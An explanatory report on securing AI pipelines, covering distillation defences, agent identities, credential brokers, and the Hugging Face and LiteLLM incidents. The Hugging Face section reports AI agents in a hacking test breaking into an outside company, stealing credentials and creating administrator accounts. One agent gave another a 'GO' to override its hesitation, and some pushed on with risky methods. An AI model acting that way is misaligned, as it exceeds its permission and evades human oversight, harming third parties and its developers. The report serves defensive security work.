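A customer can imitate a model without access to its weights by collecting a large number of its answers and training another model on them, a technique called distillation. The copy is usually partial, but it may have the abilities the customer wanted. Internal permissions don't prevent this, because customers are allowed to make each of the requests involved.

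According to the analysis of its August report, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they measurably improve another model at programming, hacking or biology. An imitator with 100 accounts would need only 100 transcripts from each, which looks like ordinary use. To detect this, a company has to compare accounts, for example by looking for shared payment details or similar questions.

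Anthropic also makes the answers less useful for training other models. It shows customers a summary of the model's reasoning and uses a smaller model to rewrite much of the text between an agent's actions. In Anthropic's tests, these steps clearly reduced what another model could learn about programming and hacking, but results for biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as not yet highly robust. Anthropic (2026) reported one case of illicit distillation from its most capable class of models between December 2025 and August 2026.

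Better defences against distillation may increase the risk that model weights are stolen. Anthropic expects theft to become more attractive as distillation becomes more expensive.

### Attackers who go beneath the access controls

Permissions are rules that software enforces, so someone who controls the software or the hardware under it can bypass them. RAND's specialists judged eight of the 38 routes feasible only for state-level attackers. Such attackers may also know of software flaws that nobody else does. A flaw in the storage service could let them read the weights without a credential, and perhaps without leaving a record.

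Cloud providers already have access beneath the controls. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum post, argues that the large technology companies that host Anthropic's models could extract the weights from their own machines, although Anthropic had promised protection against corporate spies. The post is not evidence that any of them has tried. RAND recommends confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data encrypted in memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it. The specialists overwhelmingly agreed on its value, but in 2024 it wasn't ready for regular use with large models.

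They disagreed about what would stop a determined state. Some thought level 3 measures might be enough, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the most capable attackers. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on Anthropic's 2026 policy, reports that the company now recommends level 4 for the whole industry, including protection against insiders as senior as the chief executive.

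The distinction between states and other attackers is also becoming less useful for planning. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that models such as Mythos Preview may now hack as well as some of the best-resourced attackers. If so, a criminal group with access to such a model could attempt attacks that companies have left out of their plans because they assumed only a state could carry them out.

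## Giving AI agents access to the pipeline

The easiest way to give an AI agent access to a pipeline is to run it under the account of the person who started it, because this needs no setup. For example, when a researcher opens a coding agent on a laptop, the agent can use every login stored there. This gives the agent far more access than its task needs, and the audit trail records its actions as the researcher's.

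Suppose the researcher asks the agent to summarise last week's test scores. The task needs one permission, to read the scores, but the researcher's login in the earlier worked example grants at least five, including write access to the model store.

An agent can be easier to mislead than the researcher who already had that access. It may follow instructions hidden in the web pages and files it reads, an attack known as prompt injection. It also works much faster than a person, so a mistake can spread to hundreds of files before anyone looks.

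Letting an agent use a researcher's login also undermines the audit trail. NHI Mgmt Group points out in an analysis of agent logins that such an agent looks identical to its user in logs and tokens. An investigator then doesn't know whether to question the researcher or read the agent's instructions. An administrator also can't block the agent without locking out the researcher.

### A separate identity for each run

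It is safer to give each run of an agent its own identity and a token that names both the agent and the person it works for. The platform that starts the run can vouch for it, just as a cluster vouches for a training job, and the token service can exchange that statement for a narrow access token. For the test-score task, a simplified token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "token-service",
  "sub": "researcher-14",
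  "act": { "sub": "score-agent, run 0932" },
  "aud": "score-store",
  "scope": "read scores of model-a",
  "task": "weekly summary",
  "iat": 1790000000,
  "exp": 1790000900
}
```

The token's subject is the researcher, and its "act" (actor) field names the agent. WorkOS, which sells login software, describes tokens of this kind that also name the client, the application through which the agent connects. The score store can copy the researcher's and agent's names into its log. Including the run number lets an investigator distinguish one faulty run from 40 normal runs of the same agent.

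The store should allow a request only if the researcher has permission to make it and the token covers it. The agent then never has more access than the researcher, and usually has much less. If the researcher leaves the project, the agent loses its access as well.

Agents' tasks take from a minute to several days, so a fixed expiry time would be too short for some and too long for others. The token above lasts 15 minutes, and the token service can renew it while the platform lists the run as open, so access ends at most 15 minutes after the task does.

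Some agents start other agents and divide the work among them. Each new agent needs its own identity, and its permissions should be a subset of those held by the agent that started it. If the summarising agent asks a second agent to make the charts, the second agent might get the finished averages but not the individual scores. As with temporary access for people, no agent should be able to create accounts or grant permissions.

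### Keeping keys away from the model

Many outside services accept only a permanent key, and a key that appears in the text a model reads is hard to contain. The software around the model may copy that text into conversation histories, logs, memory files, generated code and error messages. A stranger may also be able to get the key by asking the model for it. METR's agent, for example, revealed a key to an attacker.

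A credential broker is a program that holds the keys and makes authenticated calls on the agent's behalf. A call might go like this:

1. The agent asks the broker to use a connection called "model registry" to read one entry.
2. The broker checks the agent's token and the rules for that connection.
3. If the rules require approval, the broker holds the request until a person decides.
4. The broker adds the key and sends the request to the one address registered for that connection.
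5. The broker removes any credentials from the reply, passes it to the agent and records the call.

The key doesn't appear in the model's text or in the environment where the agent runs its code. An attacker who takes control of the agent can misuse the connection during the run, but can't steal the key and use it later.

The broker becomes a valuable target because it holds many keys. Project Navi, in a response to NIST, proposes dividing the work among three separate containers: an untrusted agent, a hardened broker, and a privileged program that carries out the actions. Giving the broker short-lived tokens wherever a service supports them would also help, as would using different brokers for model weights and everyday tools.

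### A test of one vault

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a broker called Corvic Security Vault. All five authors work for Corvic AI, which makes the vault, and they ran the test on 27 September 2026 in their own account on the company's platform.

The researchers ran two experiments in the isolated environment where agents' code runs. Each experiment had access to one connection, either to GitHub or to FRED, a database of economic statistics. The researchers wrote down the expected result of each of their 16 checks beforehand.

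| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Call GitHub without supplying a key | GitHub accepted the call and recognised the account |
| Search 20 environment variables and 12 usual storage places for keys | No key found |
| Call three websites that send back whatever they receive | No key in the replies |
| Call OpenAI's service, which the vault had no connection for | OpenAI refused because the call had no key |
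| Ask Amazon's and Google's clouds for the machine's own credentials | No answer within six seconds |

The successful GitHub call matters because an environment with no network access would have passed most of the other checks. Together, the call and those checks show that the vault added the key where the agent could not see it and sent it only to the right address.

All 16 security checks gave the expected result, but the FRED connection didn't work. FRED requires the key in the web address, and the vault was set up to send it in a request header. The researchers scored this failure separately from the security checks because it exposed nothing. Only one of the two connections worked, so the evidence that the vault can use a key while keeping it hidden comes from a single service.

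Kenney and colleagues call the study small and say it is not a certification. All 16 checks passed, but the researchers chose the checks themselves, and even 16 passes in a random sample would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 17%. They didn't test what happens when an approved address redirects a request elsewhere or when an attacker controls the approved service. They also didn't verify how the vault encrypts keys, whether its audit log is complete, or which administrators can get in.

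The researchers also used their own judgement to score eight threats with and without the vault, multiplying likelihood by impact for a maximum of 25. The score for connections with excessive permissions fell only from 20 to 15, because a vault doesn't change what a key allows. Prompt injection fell from 25 to 12, and the researchers note that no published defence fully prevents it. The largest fall, from 25 to 4, was for people pasting keys into prompts. That seems generous, because a vault removes the need to paste a key but doesn't stop anyone from doing it. The researchers themselves recommend a separate filter to detect and block pasted keys.

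### Proposals for a common standard

Companies can build all of this today, but their agents will be hard to recognise outside the company without a common format. NIST set out the open questions in a February 2026 concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. These include whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need, and how to link its actions to a person's authorisation. NIST wants to answer these questions with existing standards, including SPIFFE and OAuth, the basis of the token exchange described earlier.

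The planned project covers agents inside an organisation but not agents from untrusted outside sources. It would therefore help a developer manage its own coding agents, but not decide how far to trust a labelling contractor's agent. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference announcement *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In November 2026, NIST had a summary of the comments on its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* page and was still inviting more.

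Several proposals are before the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The furthest advanced is *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include staff of OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and the login company Okta. The draft treats an agent much like any other program with a workload identity, and uses OAuth to pass on a user's authority. An IETF working group has adopted it and is continuing it under a new name.

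Other drafts focus on the user's consent. The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Extension* for agents, which has expired, requires the user to approve a named agent and the agent to prove its identity before it receives the token. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) has a similar aim but defines no new fields. It binds each token to a key and narrows the permissions when one token is exchanged for another. The IETF's *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026), another early draft, adds evidence that the user consented and covers delegation through several agents in a row.

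User consent suits an assistant that works for one person, but it suits a pipeline less well because an agent that checks new data every night has no user present to approve its access. A workload identity with a named owner makes more sense for that agent. A user's consent also shouldn't override the company's rules, since a researcher who is allowed to read licensed newspapers may not be entitled to let an outside agent read them.

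*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) is a draft that would link records of what the user wanted, whom the user authorised, what the rules allowed and what the agent did. Existing logs often show isolated events. With linked records, an investigator could see whether an agent went beyond its instructions or followed bad ones.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

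In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Agents in the test searched for its answers and broke into Hugging Face, which held some of them. They gained access to the systems that process datasets, collected credentials there and used them to move between clusters. According to OpenAI's August 2026 *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents went from one processing job to administrator-level access on several clusters in less than 13 hours.

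The credentials they obtained differed greatly in reach.

| Credential | What it opened |
|---|---|
| 14 users' access tokens, left in a public dataset | Write access to Hugging Face through those users' accounts |
| A processing machine's temporary credentials | In one run, only that machine and its job |
| A connector that several clusters shared | Administrator access to those clusters |
| A key that signs identity tokens | New, valid tokens whenever the agent wanted one |
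| A key to the company's private network | A network with 181 devices |

Least privilege worked in the second row. An agent used one machine's credentials to request a list of other jobs and their secrets, and the cluster denied the request. Agents in other runs found ways to get wider access, and the shared connector gave them the most. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the technology company noze, a setup mistake had put the connector's account in a group with full administrator rights. A reach graph like the one described earlier would have shown an arrow from that account to every cluster it served.

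SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a commentary for security staff, recommends least privilege, short-lived credentials and closer monitoring of program accounts in response. Of these, least privilege would probably have helped most. Expiry could have disabled the 14 public tokens if they had been online long enough. But it would have done little against agents this fast, and nothing once the agents had the signing key.

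OpenAI had a similar weakness. Many of its research workloads shared one credential for an internal package store until early July, when the company removed the credential from new workloads.

### What the records showed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company recovered more than 17,000 events. Its fuller account eleven days later, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), put the total at about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, with 7,677 on the busiest day, or one every 11 seconds. Most of the actions failed, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026).

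Reading 17,600 events at a minute each would take one person about 37 working days. Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the sequence, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys in hours. It first tried commercial models from Anthropic, but their safety filters blocked much of the work because the logs were full of attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company.

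The agents had encoded their traffic, and noze reports that a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that turned up after decoding. A company that replaced only the secrets found by the plain search would have left the others working.

The records were less useful during the intrusion. Several monitoring systems raised alerts, but nothing combined them or marked them as urgent, and much of the activity took place over a weekend. OpenAI also missed early signs. On 27 June, one of its monitoring tools flagged unusual activity from the same hacking test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

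Hugging Face could list thousands of actions but couldn't tell whose agents had performed them, because the agents were using other people's credentials. OpenAI identified the agents as its own on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, and the same outside account appeared in Hugging Face's records.

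*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the agents read five datasets related to the hacking tests, and that the only customer records they read were operational data about searches. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes to the code, according to noze, but OpenAI describes a draft change to a private repository that was never merged and whose branch was later deleted. By both accounts, nothing harmful reached Hugging Face's published software.

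### The repairs

Hugging Face fixed the flaws in its data processing, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution. It tightened the rules on which jobs its clusters will start, and blocked jobs from reaching the cloud service that issues a machine's credentials. Serious alerts now reach staff within minutes, every day of the week.

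OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. The company later took the package store out of that research environment, restricted outgoing connections and began adding decoys that trigger alerts. It is also extending a system in which AI models check agents' reasoning and actions for signs of trouble. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

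OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company improved the monitoring with this incident in mind, so the next incident will be a fairer test.

### How much an agent may do alone

Narrow permissions can make an agent useless. Like researchers, agents often need files that nobody thought of beforehand. If an agent has to stop and request access to each one, the researcher may give it their own login.

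A good compromise is to let agents act freely where a team can undo the result, and to require approval where it can't. Kenney and colleagues recommend approval for deletions, publication, changes to permissions, bulk exports and expensive calls, among others. In an AI pipeline, the rules might look like this:

| Agent's action | Can the team undo it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read scores or its own job's logs | Nothing to undo | Allow |
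| Edit code on a separate branch | Yes | Allow, and review before merging |
| Start a small training run | No, but the cost is limited | Allow up to a set budget |
| Send internal data outside the company | No | Require approval |
| Delete a checkpoint | No | Require approval |
| Publish a model | No, because others may copy it | Require two people's approval |
| Create accounts or grant permissions | Only if someone finds them all | Refuse |

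A team can require fewer approvals by making more actions reversible. If an agent can add a new version of a dataset but not overwrite the old one, a bad edit wastes some storage and an afternoon's work. The agent can then make the edit without approval and needs approval only to use the new version in the main training run.

Approval becomes worthless if agents have to ask for it too often. Suppose a company's agents complete 200 runs a day with 40 actions each, or 8,000 actions. At 30 seconds per approval, reviewing every action would take 67 hours a day, the work of about eight people. If only 1% of actions need approval, reviewers can spend three minutes on each of the 80 requests and finish in four hours. Runs also spend less time waiting. If each approval takes five minutes to arrive, a run that needs 40 approvals waits more than three hours, but at 1% the average run waits two minutes.

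Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how quickly people stop reading agents' approval requests, but the trade-off can be calculated from assumed figures. If reviewers with a long list of actions to check get tired and stop one harmful action in ten, while reviewers with a short list stay careful and stop nine in ten, the short list is safer as long as it includes more than a ninth of the harmful actions on the long one. Choosing the right actions for the list therefore matters more than making it long.

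SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), an identity company's response to NIST, likewise favours review points that don't interrupt every interaction. SpruceID also wants each request for extra permission to make sense on its own. A reviewer learns little from a request to "continue with cleanup", but can judge a request in a minute if it lists the 14 model checkpoints the agent wants to delete, their size and who last used them. The broker should fill in these facts, because the agent's own description may be wrong.

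Approval must also come from someone authorised to give it. During the July intrusion, one agent hesitated because its next step seemed unauthorised. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that another agent then posted "GO", with a six-minute deadline, on a message board the agents had improvised. An approval should therefore reach the broker from a verified person, through a channel that no agent can write to.

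Another AI model can do some of the reviewing. OpenAI's coding tool Codex has an "auto-review" mode, in which a second model checks actions that need elevated permissions and blocks them or refers them to the user. In early experiments on records from the July incident, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Fatigue doesn't affect a reviewing model, but the model can make the same mistake thousands of times, and an attacker may be able to mislead it with the same text that misled the agent. A reviewing model is better suited to reducing the number of requests people see than to approving the release of a model.

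Agents also need an acceptable way to stop when they can't finish a task. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%) of the hacking test's 898 tasks, yet those tasks made up 93% of the ones the agents discussed on their message board. The agents rarely stopped when a task seemed impossible, and some turned to increasingly risky methods. Tighter permissions will make more tasks impossible, so each access denial should include instructions for requesting access or reporting that the agent can't finish. During training, developers should also reward honest reports of failure, or agents will learn to treat each denial as an obstacle to get around.

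## How the LiteLLM release pipeline was compromised twice

In October 2026, an attacker used a leaked key to an AI agent platform to take over the release pipeline of LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to many AI providers. It was the second time that year somebody had published malware under LiteLLM's name. The developers had rebuilt their pipeline after the first attack, in March, so comparing the two attacks is a way to test the controls.

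A gateway is an attractive target because of the credentials near it. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports a warning from the security company Socket that an infected copy of LiteLLM can run alongside keys to AI services, cloud identities and database logins. Socket puts LiteLLM's downloads at about 23 million a week.

### March: a scanner that could read the publishing token

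The March attack began in another project, Trivy, an open-source program from Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities. In late February, an attacker exploited a badly configured build workflow to steal one of Trivy's access tokens. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and began replacing its credentials. According to Trend Micro, Aqua didn't replace them all at once, and the attackers may have seen some of the new ones. On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP used still-valid credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy.

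LiteLLM's pipeline automatically installed the Trivy scanner. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name three weaknesses that helped the attackers. All the build steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read secrets meant for the publishing step. Those secrets included permanent credentials for publishing on PyPI, the Python package registry. The pipeline also didn't specify which version of Trivy to install, so it installed the malicious one.

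The scanner only needed to read code and report what it found, but it also had access that would let it publish LiteLLM, which nobody had decided to grant.

Pinning Trivy to a specific version might not have prevented the compromise. TeamPCP also changed 76 of the 77 version tags on Trivy's GitHub Action to point to malicious code, so a project pinned to one of those tags would still have run the malware. Pinning the action to a commit hash avoids this.

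On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, followed soon afterwards by version 1.82.8. Both uploads bypassed LiteLLM's pipeline, so the project's GitHub page had no matching release. The malware collected cloud keys, database passwords and Kubernetes tokens and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) reports that the attack was discovered because the package crashed inside a code editor.

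### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

Estimates of how long the two versions were available differ. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says about 40 minutes. PyPI's incident report on LiteLLM gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, which blocks further downloads. About half of that time passed before anyone reported the malware, and the other half before PyPI acted on the report.

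The download figures fit the longer estimate better. PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute across all versions, so 40 minutes would have produced only about 68,000 installations.

PyPI estimates that 40–50% of installations fetched whatever version was newest. Users who had pinned an earlier version were safe. So were users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, because the developers had pinned the versions of the image's components.

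In August, the security company Hudson Rock analysed an archive of data stolen in this attack. The archive held 153 gigabytes in 433,909 files, according to Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026). Hudson Rock linked 118,829 sets of data from build machines to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud, Samsung and Cisco. CloudSEK counted close to 2,500 organisations in a separate dataset but stressed that these were exposures, not confirmed breaches.

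Many of the files contain passwords or keys but nothing that shows whose they are, so nobody can warn the people affected. The archive surfaced almost five months after the attack. Any permanent key in it would still have worked then unless its owner had replaced it.

### The rebuilt pipeline

LiteLLM stopped all releases for a week, replaced its keys and hired outside investigators. On 30 March it released version 1.83.0 through a new pipeline. Dholakia, in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, and IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* describe the main repairs:

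- Security scans and tests run in isolated environments, and releases have a repository of their own.
- The pipeline publishes to PyPI through trusted publishing and no longer stores an upload token.
- The pipeline signs every Docker image, and nobody can change a release's version label after publication.
- Only an account tied to one laptop in LiteLLM's office can approve a release.

The team also deleted about 6,000 old branches, which attackers might have used to run code in the build system, and began identifying outside build steps by their hashes. Some of the work took longer than the announcement implied. In April, Dholakia and Jaffer wrote in *April Townhall Updates* that the move to isolated environments had "begun". SLSA provenance records were still only planned.

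Either isolated environments or trusted publishing would probably have stopped the March attack on its own, because the scanner would have found no publishing token to steal. Signing would have helped less, because it covered Docker images and the attackers uploaded Python packages.

### October: from a published key to an owner's account

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the second attack to a mistake on 27 May, when someone added a settings file to one of LiteLLM's public repositories. The file contained the master key to the company's own copy of its Agent Platform, an experimental tool in which AI agents write code and propose it to GitHub projects. The team quickly noticed, overwrote the change, and recognised that the exposed keys needed to be revoked, but nobody revoked the master key.

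Overwriting a change on GitHub doesn't remove copies that other people have made, and the old version may remain available to anyone with its address. Jensen and Wang's analysis links to the old version. Revoking the credential was therefore the only fix certain to work.

On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, an attacker used the key to enter the platform. There they found the GitHub token that the agents used to propose changes. It belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave full control of every repository. GitHub issues this type of token after a two-factor login and doesn't ask for the second factor again when someone uses the token for sensitive actions.

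The agents needed permission to write code on a separate branch and ask for a review, but they could also change the rules for the whole organisation because somebody had given them a person's login instead of an account of their own.

The attacker used the new access the same day. According to the timeline in The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), they added code to temporary branches in two repositories between 22:11 and 22:12 UTC. The code ran in the build system and sent the secrets it found to an outside address. Minutes later, the attacker deleted the records of both runs. The stolen secrets included the GitHub tokens of two engineers who could approve changes, and tokens for other internal systems. On those systems, the attacker mainly looked for keys to AI services.

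Two of the March repairs had not closed this route. The team had deleted 6,000 old branches, but the attacker could create new ones. The team had also removed stored tokens from PyPI publishing, but builds in other repositories could still read engineers' personal tokens. A reach graph would have shown a path from an experimental agent tool to the release pipeline.

LiteLLM at first suspected a different route. In its notice of 21 October, it said that the attacker had probably entered an internal copy of the gateway through a recently patched flaw and found the tokens in the gateway's logs. LiteLLM had seen cases where Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, included a user's GitHub token in text the gateway records. On 23 October, LiteLLM added a warning that parts of the notice were inaccurate or incomplete, and named Jensen and Wang's analysis as the definitive account.

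### A malicious release with a valid signature

The attacker waited ten and a half days before using the pipeline. The times below are in UTC on 21 October.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08–11:08 | The attacker overrides GitHub's protections and changes the release pipeline |
| 11:39 | The pipeline publishes malicious version 1.107.0 on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Infected Docker images appear |
| 11:53–11:54 | The attacker deletes the records of the release runs |
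| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM's staff learn of it |
| 13:23 | PyPI blocks the package |
| 14:20 | The last infected Docker images are gone |
| About 16:10 | Someone is trying out stolen Amazon cloud credentials |

The attacker first tried a quieter method, proposing a change that would make the pipeline fetch LiteLLM's code from another repository. The proposal didn't get through the release repository's strict approval rules. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and made the change directly. The pipeline now fetched its code from "Berri-AI/litellm", which differs from the real "BerriAI/litellm" by one hyphen.

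A release still needed approval, but LiteLLM had temporarily relaxed the rule that week to ship bug fixes more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release between them. The attacker had stolen tokens from more than one engineer, and used one account to start the release and another to approve it. The AI agent in the UK AI Security Institute's test had also used a second account to approve its own code.

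Jensen and Wang don't think the relaxed rule was decisive, because the owner's token could have removed the office-laptop requirement too. They believe the attacker used separate accounts to look normal in the audit log. This seems right. The old rule would have forced the attacker to make another conspicuous change, which would have helped only if somebody was watching for it.

The rest of the pipeline worked as designed. PyPI issued an upload token because the request came from the registered workflow, and the pipeline signed the Docker images with LiteLLM's real key. Anyone who checked the signature on an infected image would have found it valid.

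One record, the Docker image's build information, did show the problem, because it named the lookalike repository as the source. Users could have rejected the image if their software had compared that name with the correct one, but a person reading it might easily have missed the hyphen.

### Discovery and damage

In both attacks, outsiders found the malware. Machluf reported the October version 27 minutes after its upload, but LiteLLM's staff didn't learn of it for nearly an hour, at around 6 a.m. in California. Removing the Docker images then took them longer than removing the Python package because they had to wake the people with access to the image registry. A company can safely let more people withdraw a release than publish one, since a mistaken withdrawal does much less harm.

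| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| First weakness the attackers used at LiteLLM | Scanner shared an environment with publishing secrets | Nobody had revoked a leaked key |
| Credentials that led to publication | Permanent PyPI token | GitHub tokens of an owner and two engineers |
| Who built the malicious version | The attackers | LiteLLM's own pipeline |
| Time available on PyPI | 40 minutes (LiteLLM) or 2 hours 32 minutes (PyPI) | 1 hour 44 minutes |
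| Official Docker images | Unaffected | Infected for 2 hours 34 minutes |
| Downloads | Over 119,000 | About 49,000 |

*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) attributes the October download figure to Wiz. If all of those downloads came from PyPI, they averaged about 470 a minute, or a fifth of LiteLLM's usual rate. In March, the malicious versions made up 40–50% of installations. The lower October figure may mean that more users pinned their versions after the first attack, but this is weak evidence because the figures come from different organisations and the download rate varies with the time of day.

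The October malware ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even for programs that didn't use LiteLLM. It searched for cloud credentials, browser logins and the login files of AI coding agents such as Codex and Claude. It also tried to read the keys in the gateway's database.

About four and a half hours after the upload, Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. By then, any one-hour token the malware had copied before PyPI blocked the package had expired. But the malware also installed tools for running commands remotely, and a machine still infected could supply fresh tokens.

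By 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. Australian police have charged two men they believe are members of TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack. Nobody has publicly identified the October attacker.

### What each control stopped

The table lists the controls in place in October. The last column is inferred from the timeline, as are the statements about what signing, trusted publishing and separate environments stopped, because nobody has rerun the attack with different settings.

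| Control | What it stopped | What it could not stop | Change that would probably have broken the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to leaked keys | Casual discovery of the settings file | Use of the master key, which still worked | Revoke the key in May and test that it no longer works |
| Limits on the agent platform | Nothing, because its token had none | Access to every repository | Give the agents an account that can only propose changes |
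| Separate build environments | The March route from scanner to publishing token | Someone who could run new code in other builds | Keep engineers' tokens out of every build |
| Protection of the release repository | The attacker's first, quiet attempt | An owner's token, which could switch it off | Require a second owner, with a physical key, to switch it off |
| Release approval | Nothing, after the team had relaxed it | One attacker with several engineers' tokens | Keep the office laptop, under a rule that no single owner can change |
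| Trusted publishing | Theft of a stored upload token | An upload by the real workflow | Hold each upload until someone approves it outside GitHub |
| Image signing | Convincing fakes from outside the pipeline | Malware from inside the pipeline | Have a separate service refuse to sign code from any other repository |
| Records of workflow runs | Nothing | Deletion by the attacker | Copy them to a protected log and alert on every deletion |

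The March repairs made an attack harder. In March, one token was enough to publish malware, while in October the attacker had to take control of the whole GitHub organisation. A single leaked key still made that possible, because a loosely managed experiment had a more powerful credential than the one used by the pipeline it could affect.

Limiting the agents' token to proposing changes would probably have helped most. The attacker could then have submitted malicious code but not approved it or switched off the rules. There is some evidence for this, since the one change the attacker proposed in the normal way failed to get approval.

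Revoking the master key was the easiest repair, and incomplete revocation contributed to both attacks. Aqua replaced its credentials in a way that may have exposed the new ones, and LiteLLM did not replace one of its keys. A company that has leaked ten keys should try all ten after revoking them to confirm that each service refuses them. This takes minutes and doesn't depend on anyone remembering which keys they have already replaced.

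Automatic expiry would have corrected the same mistake. If the master key had been valid for only 90 days, it would have stopped working by 25 August at the latest, 46 days before the attacker used it. Shortening the lifetime of the owner's token would have helped less, because the attacker could have used the master key to return to the platform and take the next token.

Protected records would have given LiteLLM the most time to react. On 10 October, the attacker deleted the records of two workflow runs within minutes of the runs, which there is rarely a good reason to do. An alert would have given staff over ten days to investigate, so it could have prevented the release even if nobody had read it until Monday morning. The deletions on 21 October came after publication, when an alert could only have shortened the exposure.

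### LiteLLM's changes since October

LiteLLM first blocked new publications and removed every account from its GitHub organisation except one that it was confident the attacker hadn't touched. It then treated every credential as stolen and began revoking them all, even those investigators had no reason to suspect. This was disruptive, but it avoided repeating the mistake made in May.

On 23 October the company replaced its signing key. LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* tells users to trust the old key's signatures only on images published before the malicious release. Since 15 November, LiteLLM has used Sigstore to sign its releases with short-lived certificates tied to the release workflow instead of a stored key.

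This probably wouldn't have stopped the October attack, because the attacker changed and ran the real workflow, which would still have received a certificate.

LiteLLM also made a new private registry available on 12 November. Customers get fixes for the most serious vulnerabilities there before the public does. LiteLLM's reason is that AI agents can help attackers turn a published fix into an attack before users have upgraded. The October malware didn't reach enterprise customers who used the company's existing private registry. However, the new registry mainly addresses flaws in LiteLLM's own code, and it is another release route to protect.

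On 30 October the company published an account of why the March repairs had failed to prevent the second attack, and made further commitments. According to its list of posts, it followed this on 2 November with changes to its release schedule and a trial of a version with long-term support. A less hurried schedule could remove the pressure that led the team to relax its approval rule. On 23 November, LiteLLM announced that the security company Trail of Bits had helped strengthen the software and that more fixes were coming.

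### What users can do

AI developers who use LiteLLM can wait before installing a new version, even though they can't control how its makers manage their keys. PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore any version published in the last few days. PyPI blocked all three malicious LiteLLM versions within hours, so a three-day cooldown would have kept them out.

PyPI also recommends a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package a project uses. Automatic builds then install the same files each time until somebody updates the list. A lock file that listed LiteLLM 1.106.2, the last safe version before the October attack, would have kept 1.107.0 out unless somebody updated it.

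Waiting to update can leave systems exposed, because some new versions fix flaws that attackers are already using. Common update tools therefore skip the cooldown for security fixes. An attacker might get past the cooldown by making a malicious version look like an urgent fix.

A cooldown also relies on somebody else finding the malware during the wait. In October, a security researcher found it, and would probably have examined the new version even if no ordinary user had installed it. In March, a user found it after their code editor crashed, and if everyone had waited three days, that crash would have come three days later.

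## Checking that the controls work

LiteLLM's team could have discovered that its leaked master key still worked by trying to log in with it once. No written policy or access table could have revealed this, so an internal reviewer or outside auditor should test the controls directly, starting with the simplest test and ending with the most disruptive.

### Trying forbidden actions

In the earlier worked example, the access table allows 12 of 60 possible permissions. The auditor tries the other 48, using each identity's own credential. All 48 attempts should fail, and each failure should appear in the audit trail.

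The auditor then tries the 12 permitted actions, because a storage service that is down refuses everything and would pass the first half of the test. The auditor also has to check the wording of each refusal, because "file not found" doesn't show that the service would have protected a file that exists. The test therefore needs dummy files with the same access rules as the real ones. Using dummy files also avoids deleting anything valuable.

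Some requests should fail even when the identity has the permission. The auditor can test this with an expired token, a token meant for another service, and an approval from the person who made the request.

### Following one credential

The access table lists only direct permissions, so the auditor next takes one credential and traces everything it can be used to reach, directly or indirectly. The best choice is one that seems unimportant, such as the experimental tool's key that LiteLLM's attacker started with in October.

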